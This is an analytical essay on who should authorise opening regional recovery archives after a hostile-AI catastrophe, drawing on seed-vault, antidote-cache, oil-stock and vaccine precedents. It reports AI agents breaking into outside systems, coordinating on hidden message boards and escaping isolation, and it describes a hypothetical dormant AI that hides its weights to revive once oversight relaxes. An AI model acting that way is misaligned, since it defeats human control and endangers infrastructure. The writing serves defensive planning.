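# Local or global authority to open regional recovery archives after an AI catastrophe

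## What a recovery archive is and what opening it involves

A recovery archive is an offline store of trusted software, designs and hardware that people could use to rebuild their computing after an AI outside human control had compromised the machines in everyday use. Companies already keep offline backups in case of ransomware, criminal software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A recovery archive serves a similar purpose for a whole region, in case nobody can trust the region's computers or the backups attached to them.

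In this scenario, a hostile AI has got into ordinary computers across much of the world. People have shut down some of the machines and networks it was using, but nobody can rule out that it is still running somewhere. Several regions each hold an archive in a guarded vault, and an archive and its guards together make up a site. Eventually somebody will have to consider breaking a seal, and the question is whether each site or nation may decide for itself when to do so, or whether one body decides for the whole world. Opening an archive too early could give the attacker the last clean machines, but waiting too long leaves hospitals, ports and waterworks without computers they can use.

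No AI system has done anything on that scale, but developers' reports from 2026 describe agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) breaking into outside computers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had entered real third-party systems in four incidents during security exercises, after a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In one, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the activity and no goal beyond the exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, agents the company had meant to keep offline traded messages on an improvised board and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure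 page by 16 October. Most were from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them only months later.

### What an archive has to contain

The vault has to hold computers as well as programs, because every machine in ordinary use is under suspicion. It also needs spare parts, a device for reading whatever medium stores the data, an operating system, and a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler has to be stored in a form that already runs, since its source code is little help to anyone without a working compiler. The vault should also contain designs for whatever the region expects to rebuild, such as network equipment or controllers for the power grid, and instructions that a person can read without a machine.

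All of this must date from before the compromise. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of how manufacturers recover from ransomware, reports that responders often mistakenly assume the newest backup is clean and restore the intruder along with the files. It recommends choosing a restore point based on evidence that it is clean, not only on how recent it is.

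The copies must also be stored where the attacker cannot reach them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested this on a small scale by attacking the stored files of AI agents that people run on their own machines. Ordinary backups could repair ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only a copy in protected storage survived, and it restored the original byte for byte in all eight attacks tested. An attack on one agent on one machine is far smaller than a hostile AI loose in a region's networks. But recovery depended on whether the compromised agent could reach the backup, which is the argument for keeping an archive offline.

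Restoring an old copy also erases legitimate changes made since the backup. In those isolation tests, each successful restoration wiped out the one such change the researchers had inserted. For an archive, the equivalent loss could be years of work, including security fixes. The keepers therefore want copies old enough to be clean and recent enough to be useful, but they have to choose without knowing when a future compromise will begin or how long it will go unnoticed. With delays like those at OpenAI, a vault that took in fresh copies every month could have stored several months of tampered copies before anyone raised an alarm. The obvious precaution would be to keep several generations of copies and never overwrite the oldest.

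### The nearest existing stores

No archive built for this purpose appears to be publicly known. The closest is the Arctic World Archive, a commercial vault deep in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, about a mile from the better-known seed vault. It stores customers' data on reels of photographic film that need no electricity and carry printed instructions for reading them. The operators expect the film to last a thousand years.

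The most relevant deposit belongs to GitHub, whose website programmers use to develop much of the world's open-source software. On 2 February 2020 GitHub took a snapshot of every active public repository (the folder that holds one project's code). The archive holds 21 terabytes of data on 186 reels, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. Most of the data is compressed and encoded as QR codes, and every reel includes a human-readable guide. GitHub left out binaries (files such as ready-to-run programs) larger than 100 kilobytes, except from repositories that at least 250 users had starred. Two years after the deposit, GitHub added the Tech Tree, a set of mostly readable works on how people make software and computers, together with the full text of Wikipedia in five languages, according to its *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. GitHub (2020) had hoped the Tech Tree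 might even help whoever inherits the vault recreate computers that could run the code.

The deposit's one real strength as a recovery archive is that the snapshot predates every AI system capable of the break-ins of 2026, though it may still contain flaws or back doors that people had already put into the code. Its great weakness is that it comes with no computers. It describes how to make a processor, but a region that had lost its trusted machines would need an industry to build one. GitHub did not design the vault for such a region. The uses it mentions are meeting a sudden need for software that has otherwise disappeared and satisfying the curiosity of future historians.

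Under the Arctic World Archive's terms, only the depositor may retrieve its data, although the archive reserves the right to exhibit material unless the depositor has asked for confidentiality. The depositor files a request, staff read the film, and within five business days the files can be downloaded from an online platform, whose cloud storage is in a Microsoft Azure data centre in Norway. The archive's *Make a Deposit* offers retrieval at any time through the same platform. Store Norske, a mining company owned by the Norwegian state, runs security and access control at the mine. GitHub's *FAQ* rules out public access to the code in the vault.

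These terms are sensible for a customer who has lost a hard drive, but they would leave a gap after an AI catastrophe. The depositor, who has the right to the data, might have no trustworthy way to request it, and the people at the mine who hold the keys have no published authority to use them on their own initiative. Neither organisation publishes a rule for that situation, and no other body appears to have published one for any comparable store.

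### The four stages of opening

A site would open an archive in four stages. It would unseal the vault, copy the contents, run the copies in isolation, and connect the resulting machines to other systems. The stages differ a good deal in their risks and in the chance of going back.

Unsealing an archive exposes its contents to theft, sabotage and accidental damage by anyone in the room. It also reveals the site's assessment of the situation to anyone watching, which could include an AI with access to the cameras or a guard's phone. The guards can close the archive again and fit a new seal, but they lose some of the certainty that nobody has touched the contents. Witnesses and a good written record can restore part of that certainty.

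A person can read the guide on GitHub's film unaided, but copying the archive's 21 terabytes of compressed QR codes practically requires a computer to decode them. A compromised computer could alter the copy without leaving a mark on the film. Staff who discover this can destroy the bad copy and make another on a different machine. A leak is harder to fix, because the attacker can study exactly what the region intends to rebuild from, and nobody can take that knowledge back. Leaking open-source code does little harm, since the attacker could have read it already, but leaking secret designs or cryptographic keys may be serious. The Arctic World Archive's ordinary procedure would be a poor fit here because the first copy goes straight onto an online platform, so copying and connecting would happen in one step.

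In the third stage, the staff start up machines that have no link to any network and find out whether the software works. The danger at this stage is a fault or a hidden program in the copy or the hardware. Wiping the machine and starting again may not remove the problem. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), a study of satellite flight software, describes a system that replays its start-up scripts from permanent memory after every reset and can bring back saved data from earlier runs, with no independent check on either. An operator who restarts a compromised satellite may therefore reload the compromise. It would be safer for a site to set the suspect machine aside and take another from the vault, but failed trials would then use up hardware.

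A system believed to be isolated may also be connected. Anthropic's exercises ran under written assurances that there was no internet access, but there was. Engineers working in a hurry at a site could just as easily overlook a radio chip or a maintenance cable.

Connecting the rebuilt machines to a network is the most dangerous stage, because it exposes them to whatever is left of the attacker while they are running old software. Code in the GitHub vault dates from 2 February 2020, so it still has the security holes that programmers have since found and fixed, and an attacker can look those holes up in the public record of the fixes. Engineers can disconnect the machines again, but that won't undo what the attacker has already done. It may have taken keys, planted copies of itself, or moved on to other regions that trusted the rebuilt machines. The sealed film would survive all this, and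 the site could go back to copying from it if it had clean computers left, but trusted hardware is easier to use up than data on film.

The rules for opening an archive can differ by stage. For example, a region might let its guards unseal and copy the archive on their own judgment but require someone else's agreement before anyone plugs in a cable.

### Containment, neutralization and the timing of recovery

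*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) offers the most useful framework for deciding when it is safe to connect. The paper is about what to do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control, and it focuses on incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

The response begins with containment, which means cutting the AI off from what it needs to survive and operate. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The measures become more severe with the severity of the incident. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre, intermediate ones shut down computing clusters and parts of the network, and the most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and production that would itself be a catastrophe for billions of people. Containment stops the damage from growing but does not have to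 destroy the AI, which may survive in a confined or dormant state.

Neutralization, the next step, is meant to remove the threat before anyone relaxes the containment measures. Gruetzemacher argues that restoring the networks while the threat survives would return people to roughly where they were before containment. If an AI is actively working to undermine human control, each measure should therefore stay in force until someone has verified that lifting it is safe.

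His main example is a dormant program. Before it is contained, the AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. It leaves behind a small program with the credentials to reach those devices. The program collects news articles and communications and waits for signs that the world is relaxing its defences. When they appear, it issues a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, and the pieces start to run together as one system, which can now also draw on the lessons of its first failure.

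This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges its difficulties. The revived system would be very slow, and collecting credentials for so many devices would take long planning and considerable skill at hacking or persuasion. The example is still directly relevant to archives, because a region that announces its recovery and reconnects its computers produces the news that such a program would be monitoring for. A site that opened quietly and kept its machines isolated would give the program much less evidence of recovery, but a worldwide vote to open would be hard to keep out of the news.

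A small real case shows how easily people can resume too soon. After an outage on 4 July 2026, OpenAI's security team closed a known hole in the internal server that its agents had been misusing, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also happened to wipe the agents' message board. The people in charge took the fault they had fixed for the whole problem, and the company restarted its security evaluations. By 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilt server, agents had found new routes to the internet and set up a new board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know what it meant. The company had run agents with the same tendencies on the repaired system, so nothing had lain dormant in Gruetzemacher's sense.

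The surest remedy that Gruetzemacher considers is to leave some containment in place indefinitely and replace the network and computing equipment outright. That would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. He doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival, and it would clearly be expensive. A recovery archive can be thought of as a first stock of replacement equipment bought in advance. It would make the remedy somewhat more realistic for the few systems a region needs most.

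He writes that containing the threat is enough to begin recovery, though recovery will go better if the threat has been eliminated first. In the early stages of opening, a site can unseal and copy the archive and run machines in isolation while keeping every containment measure in force. It begins to relax containment only when it connects the machines to the outside, and most of the disagreement about who should decide is about that step.

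The framework offers little guidance on who should decide. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his scope. He also names the lack of discussion of international coordination as one of the paper's most significant limitations, even though he thinks no single nation could manage a widespread incident without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. These omissions matter to a person holding the key to a vault, who needs to know whether the attack is real, whether the threat has gone, and whose word to accept on each point.

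### Two arrangements and two errors

Under local authority, each site or nation may decide for itself whether to open its archive. Under global authority, no archive may be opened until a single body or a worldwide vote approves. The main arrangement between these two is conditional authority, in which the power to open passes to the sites only when set conditions are met, such as a long loss of contact with the central authority.

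A false opening is the opening of an archive that should have stayed shut, either because the alarm was false or because the catastrophe is real but the attacker is still active. The second mistake is likely to be worse, because the attacker can exploit it. The harm also depends on how far the site went. Unlocking the door and then locking it again is a nuisance, but the damage may be beyond repair if the site has connected the region's only clean machines to a compromised network.

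A missed opening is the reverse, an archive left shut when people needed it. The harm grows each day. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains or break them down completely, and that losing power would endanger people on life support. Missed openings are also harder to recognise, even afterwards, because if a site stays shut and its region suffers, nobody can be sure that opening it would have helped.

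There is no record of anyone facing this choice, so the evidence has to come from related fields where people already argue over who may release a guarded reserve or use a dangerous power: seed vaults, antidote caches, oil and vaccine stockpiles, the internet's master keys, and the command of nuclear weapons. None of those cases involved an AI adversary. When a gene bank asks for its seeds back from Svalbard, nobody has to wonder whether an attacker has forged the request and the reports of a failed harvest behind it. Nuclear planners did have to consider an intelligent enemy, but that enemy was human, not an AI that might be running on the computers they used to check the warning.

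## The case for letting each site decide

The best argument for local authority is that people in a region learn first that they need their archive. When a port can no longer unload ships or a hospital loses its patient records, they know within hours. A world body would hear later, over networks that engineers may have shut down or that nobody trusts. It would then have to weigh the report against others from places it knows just as little about. A site that may act on its own judgment needs no working link to anyone, and no central body can block it, whether through deadlock or because the attacker controls that body. If the guards open an archive by mistake, the damage may be limited to one broken seal, with every other archive still shut.

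Guards can tell that their region needs the archive, but they have no special knowledge of whether the attacker is still active. The dormant program that Gruetzemacher imagines could be hiding on devices anywhere in the world. The case for local authority is therefore strong for unsealing, copying and running machines in isolation, but much weaker for connecting them. A defender of local authority could answer that a central body may not be able to tell either, so a region that waits for its verdict may wait for ever.

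Supporters can also argue that ownership gives a region a claim to the contents of an archive it has paid for and filled with its own software, even if its judgment is no better than anyone else's. How much that claim matters in practice depends on who controls access. Depositors own the contents of the Svalbard seed vault, but Norway controls access to them. The arrangement is reversed in CHEMPACK, the American network of nerve-agent antidote caches, where the federal government owns the contents and the hospitals and fire stations that store them control access.

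### Ownership and access at Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores backup seeds for gene banks, which preserve crop varieties for breeders and researchers. It holds more than 1.4 million samples from 134 institutions, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* by the Crop Trust, which runs the vault with two partners.

Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement*, storing seeds in the vault does not change who owns them. The seeds stay in sealed envelopes inside sealed boxes. The ministry may release them only to the depositor, the depositor's "successor in title" (whoever has legally taken over ownership), or someone else on the depositor's instructions.

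A depositor may withdraw any or all of its seeds at any time by giving written notice. The notice must list the boxes but need not give a reason, and nobody votes on whether the need is genuine. The governing body of the international treaty on crop genetic resources endorsed the vault in 2007 and receives a report from Norway every two years, according to FAO's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. But the agreement gives that body no part in a withdrawal.

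Norway's obligations are looser. The ministry has up to a year from receiving the notice to return the seeds. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the depositor pays for packing and shipping and must handle the export and import papers. The ministry may also end a deposit on a year's notice if a change in Norwegian government policy or vault policy requires it, and it then pays to return the seeds. If a dispute goes to arbitration, only a Norwegian court can enforce the award against the ministry.

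ICARDA, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, has put these terms to a serious test. Its headquarters and main gene bank were at Aleppo in Syria, and it lost access to the gene bank during the civil war. By then it had sent 116,484 samples to Svalbard. In September 2015 it decided to reclaim some of them. By the end of the month 128 boxes containing 38,073 samples had left the vault, and they reached Lebanon and Morocco about two weeks later, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *10 year technical and financial report 2007 - 2016*.

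Norway therefore took a few weeks, though it had allowed itself a year. Written notice was not quite enough, because ICARDA and the ministry first had to sign a formal agreement about their responsibilities in the withdrawal. NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that handles the boxes, had no permanent staff on Svalbard and scheduled only three regular openings in most years.

In September 2017 ICARDA withdrew another 52,451 samples. The two withdrawals totaled about 78 percent of its original deposit, according to the Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017). ICARDA was already refilling the vault with freshly grown seed, sending more than 15,000 samples in February 2017 and more than 7,500 at the time of the second withdrawal. Withdrawals continued until 2019, and ICARDA later returned more duplicates. The Crop Trust reports that ICARDA can now use the collection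 to re-establish its gene bank in Syria.

This is encouraging for local authority, because an institution that had lost its working collection decided for itself to withdraw its reserve, used it, and restocked the vault. A region could restock an archive's data in much the same way, but not the trusted computers it had used up. During the Syrian war, however, Norway was at peace, aircraft still flew to Svalbard, and ICARDA still had staff abroad whom the Norwegians knew. A region recovering from an AI catastrophe might have none of those advantages.

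ICARDA had the right to open its boxes, but it needed Norway's cooperation to reach them. Even a body with no role in the Deposit Agreement could control access. In March 2012 the fire authority in Longyearbyen, the nearby town, allowed only staff of NordGen and Norway's state building agency to enter until the keepers had agreed on better safety measures, which took a year. Deposits continued, so the restriction did little harm.

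A region whose only archive is in another country has local authority only while the host country is willing and able to unlock the vault. The region can avoid this dependence by keeping a copy at home under its own guards. Similarly, Norway normally requires depositors to duplicate their seeds in another suitable gene bank before sending them to Svalbard.

### When the depositor no longer exists

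ICARDA lost the use of a building, but its management survived and could sign a letter. After an AI catastrophe, the depositor might be a ministry that has stopped functioning or a company whose officers nobody can find. The seed agreement's only provision for this case allows a transfer to the successor in title. It has no procedure for proving succession or choosing between competing claimants.

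In practice Norway, as the keeper, would have to judge the claims, at least until a court or an arbitrator did. It would then be making the decision that the ownership rule had reserved for the depositor. A cautious keeper would probably leave the boxes shut, because handing them to the wrong claimant is an obvious breach and keeping them a little longer is not. With a recovery archive, that caution could easily keep it closed when it needed to be opened.

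The problem also weakens the ownership argument, which works well when the owner and the people in need are the same, as they were at ICARDA. If a software company owns the archive and collapses, the people whose waterworks have failed may have the greatest need but no legal title. The case for giving them the archive must then rest on their need, which again raises the question of who judges it.

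A depositor could prevent some of this by naming its successors in advance, in order of priority. The clause that allows a transfer on the depositor's instructions seems broad enough for a gene bank to do this. An archive's list would have to name people whom the guards could recognise without a computer, and it would need regular updating.

### Antidote caches that need no federal permission

Nerve agents such as sarin can kill within minutes, and some insecticides poison people in the same way. The United States keeps antidotes in its Strategic National Stockpile but promises delivery only within 12 hours. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which then ran the stockpile, therefore placed sealed containers of antidotes around the country under the name CHEMPACK. The federal preparedness agency, ASPR, now lists about 1,974 containers at some 1,330 locations, mostly hospitals and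 fire stations, on its page *CHEMPACK*. Each container can treat 454 or 1,000 people, depending on the type.

The federal government still owns the drugs, but there is no federal request process. State and local officials decide when to use them, according to ASPR's *CHEMPACK Program*. Some places also give authority to individual clinicians. According to Hall's *Oregon's CHEMPACK Program* (2024), any clinician in Oregon with reason to believe that an exposure has happened may request a container. In New York, the attending physician of an emergency department may order an opening, and a hospital that stores a container can open it at that doctor's request and notify the county and state afterwards. In California, Kern County Public Health requires notice immediately after a container goes out, but the notice must never delay the delivery.

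This is the closest existing model for local authority under time pressure, and its rationale also applies to archives, because waiting harms people near the site and they can see the harm. But a doctor whose patient has pinpoint pupils and is struggling to breathe has good evidence of poisoning, whereas a dead computer network has many possible causes. A hostile AI could also exploit a clean computer that someone connects too soon, a risk with no equivalent in giving a nerve agent antidote.

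The doctors also work under rules that the owner wrote. CDC's *CHEMPACK Program Description* (2004) required a state or city that accepted containers to agree to break a seal only if a release of nerve agent, accidental or deliberate, threatened the public health security of the community and other means of saving life were insufficient. CDC gave the example of a farmer overcome by insecticide. If local antidotes could save him, or a helicopter could get him to a hospital that had them, officials had to leave the container shut.

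The reason was largely money. A federal programme tests samples of stored drugs and extends the expiry date of the rest if the samples are still potent. Once a state breaks a container's seal, the drugs inside are no longer eligible for extensions. CDC also did not promise to replace what a state had used.

In March 2012 CDC loosened the conditions so that a site could open a container regardless of the number of casualties, according to the New York State Department of Health's *CHEMPACK Guidelines* (2015). The drugs still had to be needed to save life, with no other supply available in time. Hospitals could not charge the patient for them or count on immediate replacement. At one storage hospital in New York, staff may now open a container for a single patient, according to SUNY Upstate's *Chempack, MERC and SNS (DIS M-23) Policy Executive Summary*.

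The change had a good medical reason. One severe insecticide poisoning can require more atropine, the main antidote, than most communities have in stock, according to CDC's *The Cholinergic Toxidrome*. The highest reported dose was 3,600 milligrams in 24 hours. A hospital container has a nominal capacity of 1,000 people, but by New York's packing list it holds 7,200 milligrams of atropine in vials, half of which the patient who received that dose would have used in a day.

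A site can thus be right to open its archive and still leave its neighbours without enough equipment. New York expects one container to serve several hospitals, so the state divides the contents into colour-coded shares beforehand, although officials can redirect them during an emergency. A region could do the same with an archive's trusted computers, setting some aside for the hospital and others for the power company before any dispute arises.

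### Whether exceptions become routine

The New York State Department of Health later interpreted the 2012 change to cover any condition that would cause immediate harm or death without treatment. Its examples include prolonged epileptic seizures and cardiac arrest, which can occur without exposure to nerve agents or insecticides. Another part of the same guidelines keeps the old condition that a release must have threatened the community, so a doctor could cite the guidelines for either opening or waiting. Indiana still allows opening only for insecticide accidents and nerve-agent attacks, and only after local supplies run out, according to the Indiana Department of Health's *CHEMPACK Meeting Q&A* (2023).

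A critic of local authority can reasonably see this as a warning. One state came to use a cache meant for mass chemical attacks as a reserve for cardiac arrests, and each step was easy to defend because somebody's life was at stake. A region allowed to open its archive only after an AI catastrophe might similarly start opening it for a bad ransomware attack, and then for a long power cut. It could use up its clean hardware before the catastrophe came.

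Hospitals have faced the same problem with patient records. Their software normally limits staff to the records their role requires, but in an emergency a doctor may need others. Many systems therefore let staff override the limit, usually by stating a reason, and log what they do. Security specialists call this break-glass access. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital records system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used the overrides so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional.

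Checking after the fact could not restrain them either. Røstad and Edsberg found that the log was too large to audit for misuse, and that the reasons in it were often uninformative or came from a ready-made list. A Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated a fictional hospital system and similarly found that auditing every such override was infeasible for a large hospital, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

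Nobody could have found out whether staff were prying into records they had no business reading. Røstad and Edsberg also noticed that the more informative reasons suggested ways to give staff what they needed without an override, so the ordinary limits were probably too tight. A region with poor everyday backups would face similar pressure to use its recovery archive as an everyday backup.

The natural reply is that an archive's seal is much harder to break casually than a software limit. A doctor can override a records system in seconds, without personal consequences, and the override is hard to spot among thousands of similar entries. Opening a CHEMPACK container means unlocking a cage that weighs at least 500 pounds and has a numbered seal. A monitor then alerts the federal programme, and the hospital should expect a call asking what happened to the drugs. The remaining stock loses its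 shelf-life extension. According to Hall, Oregon can get an additional container only if a site elsewhere in the country returns one. *CDC's CHEMPACK Project* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2009) conservatively estimates that a container's contents cost about $43,000.

It is plausible that these costs restrain people, but nobody appears to have tested this with data on openings, and there appears to be no public count of them. The Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Case of the Month* (2024) mentions past cases in California in which officials activated CHEMPACK after a hospital ran out of atropine for one poisoned patient, but gives neither their number nor their dates. In the case it details, a man who had swallowed insecticide needed large quantities of atropine, but the hospital had enough of its own, so the cache stayed shut. That is how the rule ought to work, though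 a teaching case chosen by the county is weak evidence of what usually happens.

The alarms are also less dependable than they seem. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed a year of records for 1,255 containers and found that 288, or 23 percent, lacked the required three temperature readings a day. CDC had not investigated most of the gaps. The audit covered only temperature monitoring, but the same device and telephone line also handled break-in alerts.

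Such a device would also be a problem for an archive because its alarm line would link the vault to the outside, which the designers should want to avoid. Monthly visual checks of the seals, which the 2004 CHEMPACK protocol also required, would be simpler and suit an archive better. Inspectors from neighbouring regions could do the checks, so that people who had no part in breaking a seal would see that it was broken.

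Attaching heavy consequences to every opening would be a mistake, because it would also discourage people who are right to open an archive. CDC's 2012 change can be read as a correction of that kind. New York's model hospital plan provides a middle course for when only one patient needs treatment. Staff remove the smallest quantity they can without breaking into a packed case, then relock the container. A site could likewise make it fairly easy to unseal an archive and copy a few files, and reserve heavy consequences for using up hardware or connecting it.

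### What a wrong opening costs

For CHEMPACK, the claim that a mistake breaks only one seal and does no other harm is nearly true. A hospital that opens its container by mistake may waste some drugs and will lose the shelf-life extension on the rest. Neighbouring hospitals may also have to look further for antidotes until somebody replaces the stock. The other containers in the country are unaffected.

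The harm from wrongly opening an archive stays local only while everything remains inside the building. If several sites hold identical contents, a leak at one exposes them all. Regions could reduce that danger by storing different software and hardware, but this would cost more and make it harder for them to help one another. Each additional site with its own authority also adds another chance that somebody will open an archive wrongly.

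Connecting machines to a shared network is harder to defend as a purely local choice. If the machines are compromised, the site endangers regions that kept their own archives sealed, and owning the machines doesn't give it the right to impose that risk.

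## The case for a single global decision

If one region's mistake could undo the recovery of all the others, the others have good reason to want a say before it acts. Their say matters more because no region can confirm on its own that the attacker is gone. Engineers can search the machines in their own territory, but the pieces of Gruetzemacher's dormant AI could be in several countries. A region could clean every computer it owned and then connect to a network that still held the other pieces. Somebody has to collect and compare the results of every region's search to find out whether the threat is gone everywhere. OpenAI's trouble with the message board shows how hard that is even inside one company with working telephones. A central body may still get the answer wrong, but if it receives honest reports, it has more evidence than any single site.

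A region that connects too early can also harm others without noticing, either because they trust its rebuilt machines or because news of its recovery activates a dormant program elsewhere. When any site may act alone, the one most inclined to think the danger has passed will probably act first. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

A global decision can also keep some archives in reserve. After a catastrophe, many regions would run short of the same things in the same week. Each might sensibly open its own archive, and within days every archive in the world could be unsealed. If the attacker were still active, it could then attack the world's whole stock of clean hardware at once. A central body could instead approve two archives, let those regions connect their rebuilt machines only to each other, and wait a month before approving more. If the trial failed, the other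 regions could learn from it without having exposed their own hardware. Regions could try to arrange such a queue among themselves, but those at the back would also have failing hospitals, and someone would have to persuade them to wait.

Most of this argument is about connecting machines. The best reason to forbid even unsealing an archive is that other regions can check a seal much more easily than they can check that running computers are isolated. Once the guards have clean computers running and a nearby hospital needs them, other regions can rely only on the guards' promise that nobody will connect the machines to a network.

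### A promise or a lock

There are two ways to make a global decision bind the sites. In the simpler one, each site holds its own keys and promises not to use them without approval. This takes few resources, and a site can still open its archive if the central body ceases to exist. But the guards are most likely to break the promise when they are desperate. Inspectors could find the broken seal afterwards, but by then the region might already have connected its machines.

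The alternative is to encrypt the archive's data so that no site can open it alone. The designers divide the decryption key among several holders, and a quorum of them must cooperate to recover it. The standard technique is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 5, there are three holders, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that numbers wrap round after 16 as the hours do on a clock, so 17 counts as 0 and 18 counts as 1. The designer picks another number at random from 0 to 16, in this case 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

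f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder receives the height at a different point:

f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11, f(3) = 14

The designer then destroys the key and the slope. Two points are enough to fix a line, so any two holders can work out both again:

- Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise by 3 in one step. Going back one step from 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5.
- Holders 1 and 3 see it rise by 6 in two steps, which is 3 per step, and again 8 − 3 = 5.
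- Holders 2 and 3 see it rise by 3 in one step. Going back two steps from 11 gives 11 − 6 = 5.

A holder can learn nothing about the key from one share alone. Holder 1 knows only that the key plus the slope equals 8. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8. If the key were 9, the slope would be 16, because 9 + 16 = 25, which wraps round to 8. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the designer chose the slope at random, so all 17 keys remain as likely as before. Without wrapping or negative slopes, holder 1 could have ruled out every key above 8. The same reasoning works for the other two holders because 17 is prime. Holder 2, for example, can match a key of 10 with a slope of 9, since 10 + 18 = 28, which wraps round to 11.

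Real systems use far larger primes, so that nobody can guess the key by trying every possibility. A larger quorum needs a curve instead of a line. If any three of five holders should be able to recover the key, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

With a quorum of two out of three, the archive can still open if one holder refuses or dies, but not if two are unreachable. The basic method also does not detect a false share. If holder 2 submits 12 instead of 11, the calculation with holder 1's share gives 4, and the staff discover the error only when the key fails to decrypt the data. Adding holder 3's share would show that something is wrong, because the three points would not lie on one line, but it would not show whose share is false.

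Once the holders have combined their shares of a key, anyone who saw the key can keep it. Each archive therefore needs its own key, or approving one opening would unlock the archives held in reserve. Encryption also protects only data, so guards could still carry computers out of the vault and use them with other software. A vault door can have several physical locks, but people with drills and a few days will probably get through it. The staff would also need a clean computer to decrypt the archive, and the most likely place to find one is inside the vault. They may have to unseal the hardware before they can use the key, so even with strong encryption, the arrangement depends partly on the staff's promise to wait for approval.

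### A unanimous decision on oil in one day

The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows how quickly governments can agree to use their reserves together. It dates from 1974, the year after an oil crisis, and most of its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, the stocks remain under national control. Some governments own theirs, and others require oil companies or a special agency to hold them.

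War in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026 and cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. The strait had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil in 2025. The director of the International Energy Agency (IEA) called an extraordinary meeting of its member governments on 10 March. The next day all 32 agreed to make 400 million barrels available, the largest release in the agency's history (IEA, 2026).

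The oil itself moved more slowly. Members in Asia and Oceania could make their stocks available immediately, but members in Europe and the Americas would start only at the end of March, according to an IEA (2026) update. The United States expected to take about 120 days to deliver the 172 million barrels it contributed, according to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026).

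Much of the preparation was already in place. The agency's staff assess the size of a disruption and recommend a response, and a formula based on oil consumption sets each member's contribution. Since 2002 the agency has run regular emergency exercises, including one held entirely by email to test communications. A body in charge of recovery archives could copy these arrangements, but it would have to run its exercises without email.

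Politics also helped. An EU diplomat said the pressure for the release came mainly from the United States, according to a Reuters report in IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026). The member governments also shared an interest in calming the oil market, and all could see the blocked tankers and rising prices. After an AI catastrophe, regions might disagree about whether the attacker was still active, with no comparable evidence to settle the question.

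The release also gives little reason to expect governments to wait for permission. IEA members may use their emergency stocks in a domestic crisis and need only inform the agency. On the day of the decision, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan would act first "rather than wait for formal IEA approval" and might start releasing oil on 16 March. Japan planned to contribute about 80 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the total. Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) also reported that Japan would go ahead whatever the agency decided.

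Extra oil from Japan would help every importing country, so nobody had much reason to object. By contrast, a region that opened its recovery archive and connected its machines before its turn would be doing what a global decision is meant to prevent. The oil case supports the claim that governments can agree quickly to act together, but it provides little evidence about whether they would hold back when a central body told them to.

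### How long a vaccine request takes

The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision is closer to a lock, because the countries that request its vaccines do not hold them. The vaccines stay with their manufacturers until the group decides to release them, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). The group was formed in 1997 after major outbreaks of meningitis in Africa, and now manages emergency vaccine stocks for meningitis, yellow fever, cholera and Ebola. Its four members are WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF, the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

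A country applies on a standard form, with laboratory confirmation of the disease, a vaccination plan and evidence that it can keep the vaccine cold. The group's secretariat circulates the request within a day. Once the four agencies have all the information they need, they have two working days to decide by consensus. UNICEF then has up to seven days to deliver.

*Global oral cholera vaccine use, 2013–2018* (Pezzoli, 2019) measured how long these steps took in cholera emergencies. The table compares those times with the targets WHO now publishes.

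| Step | Current target | Median time, 2013–2018 | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the emergency to the request | 7 days after confirmation of the outbreak | 26 days | 206 days |
| From the request to approval | 2 working days once the request is complete | 5 days | 180 days |
| From approval to arrival | 7 days | 13 days | 24 days |
| From arrival to the first vaccinations | 10 days | 15 days | 87 days |

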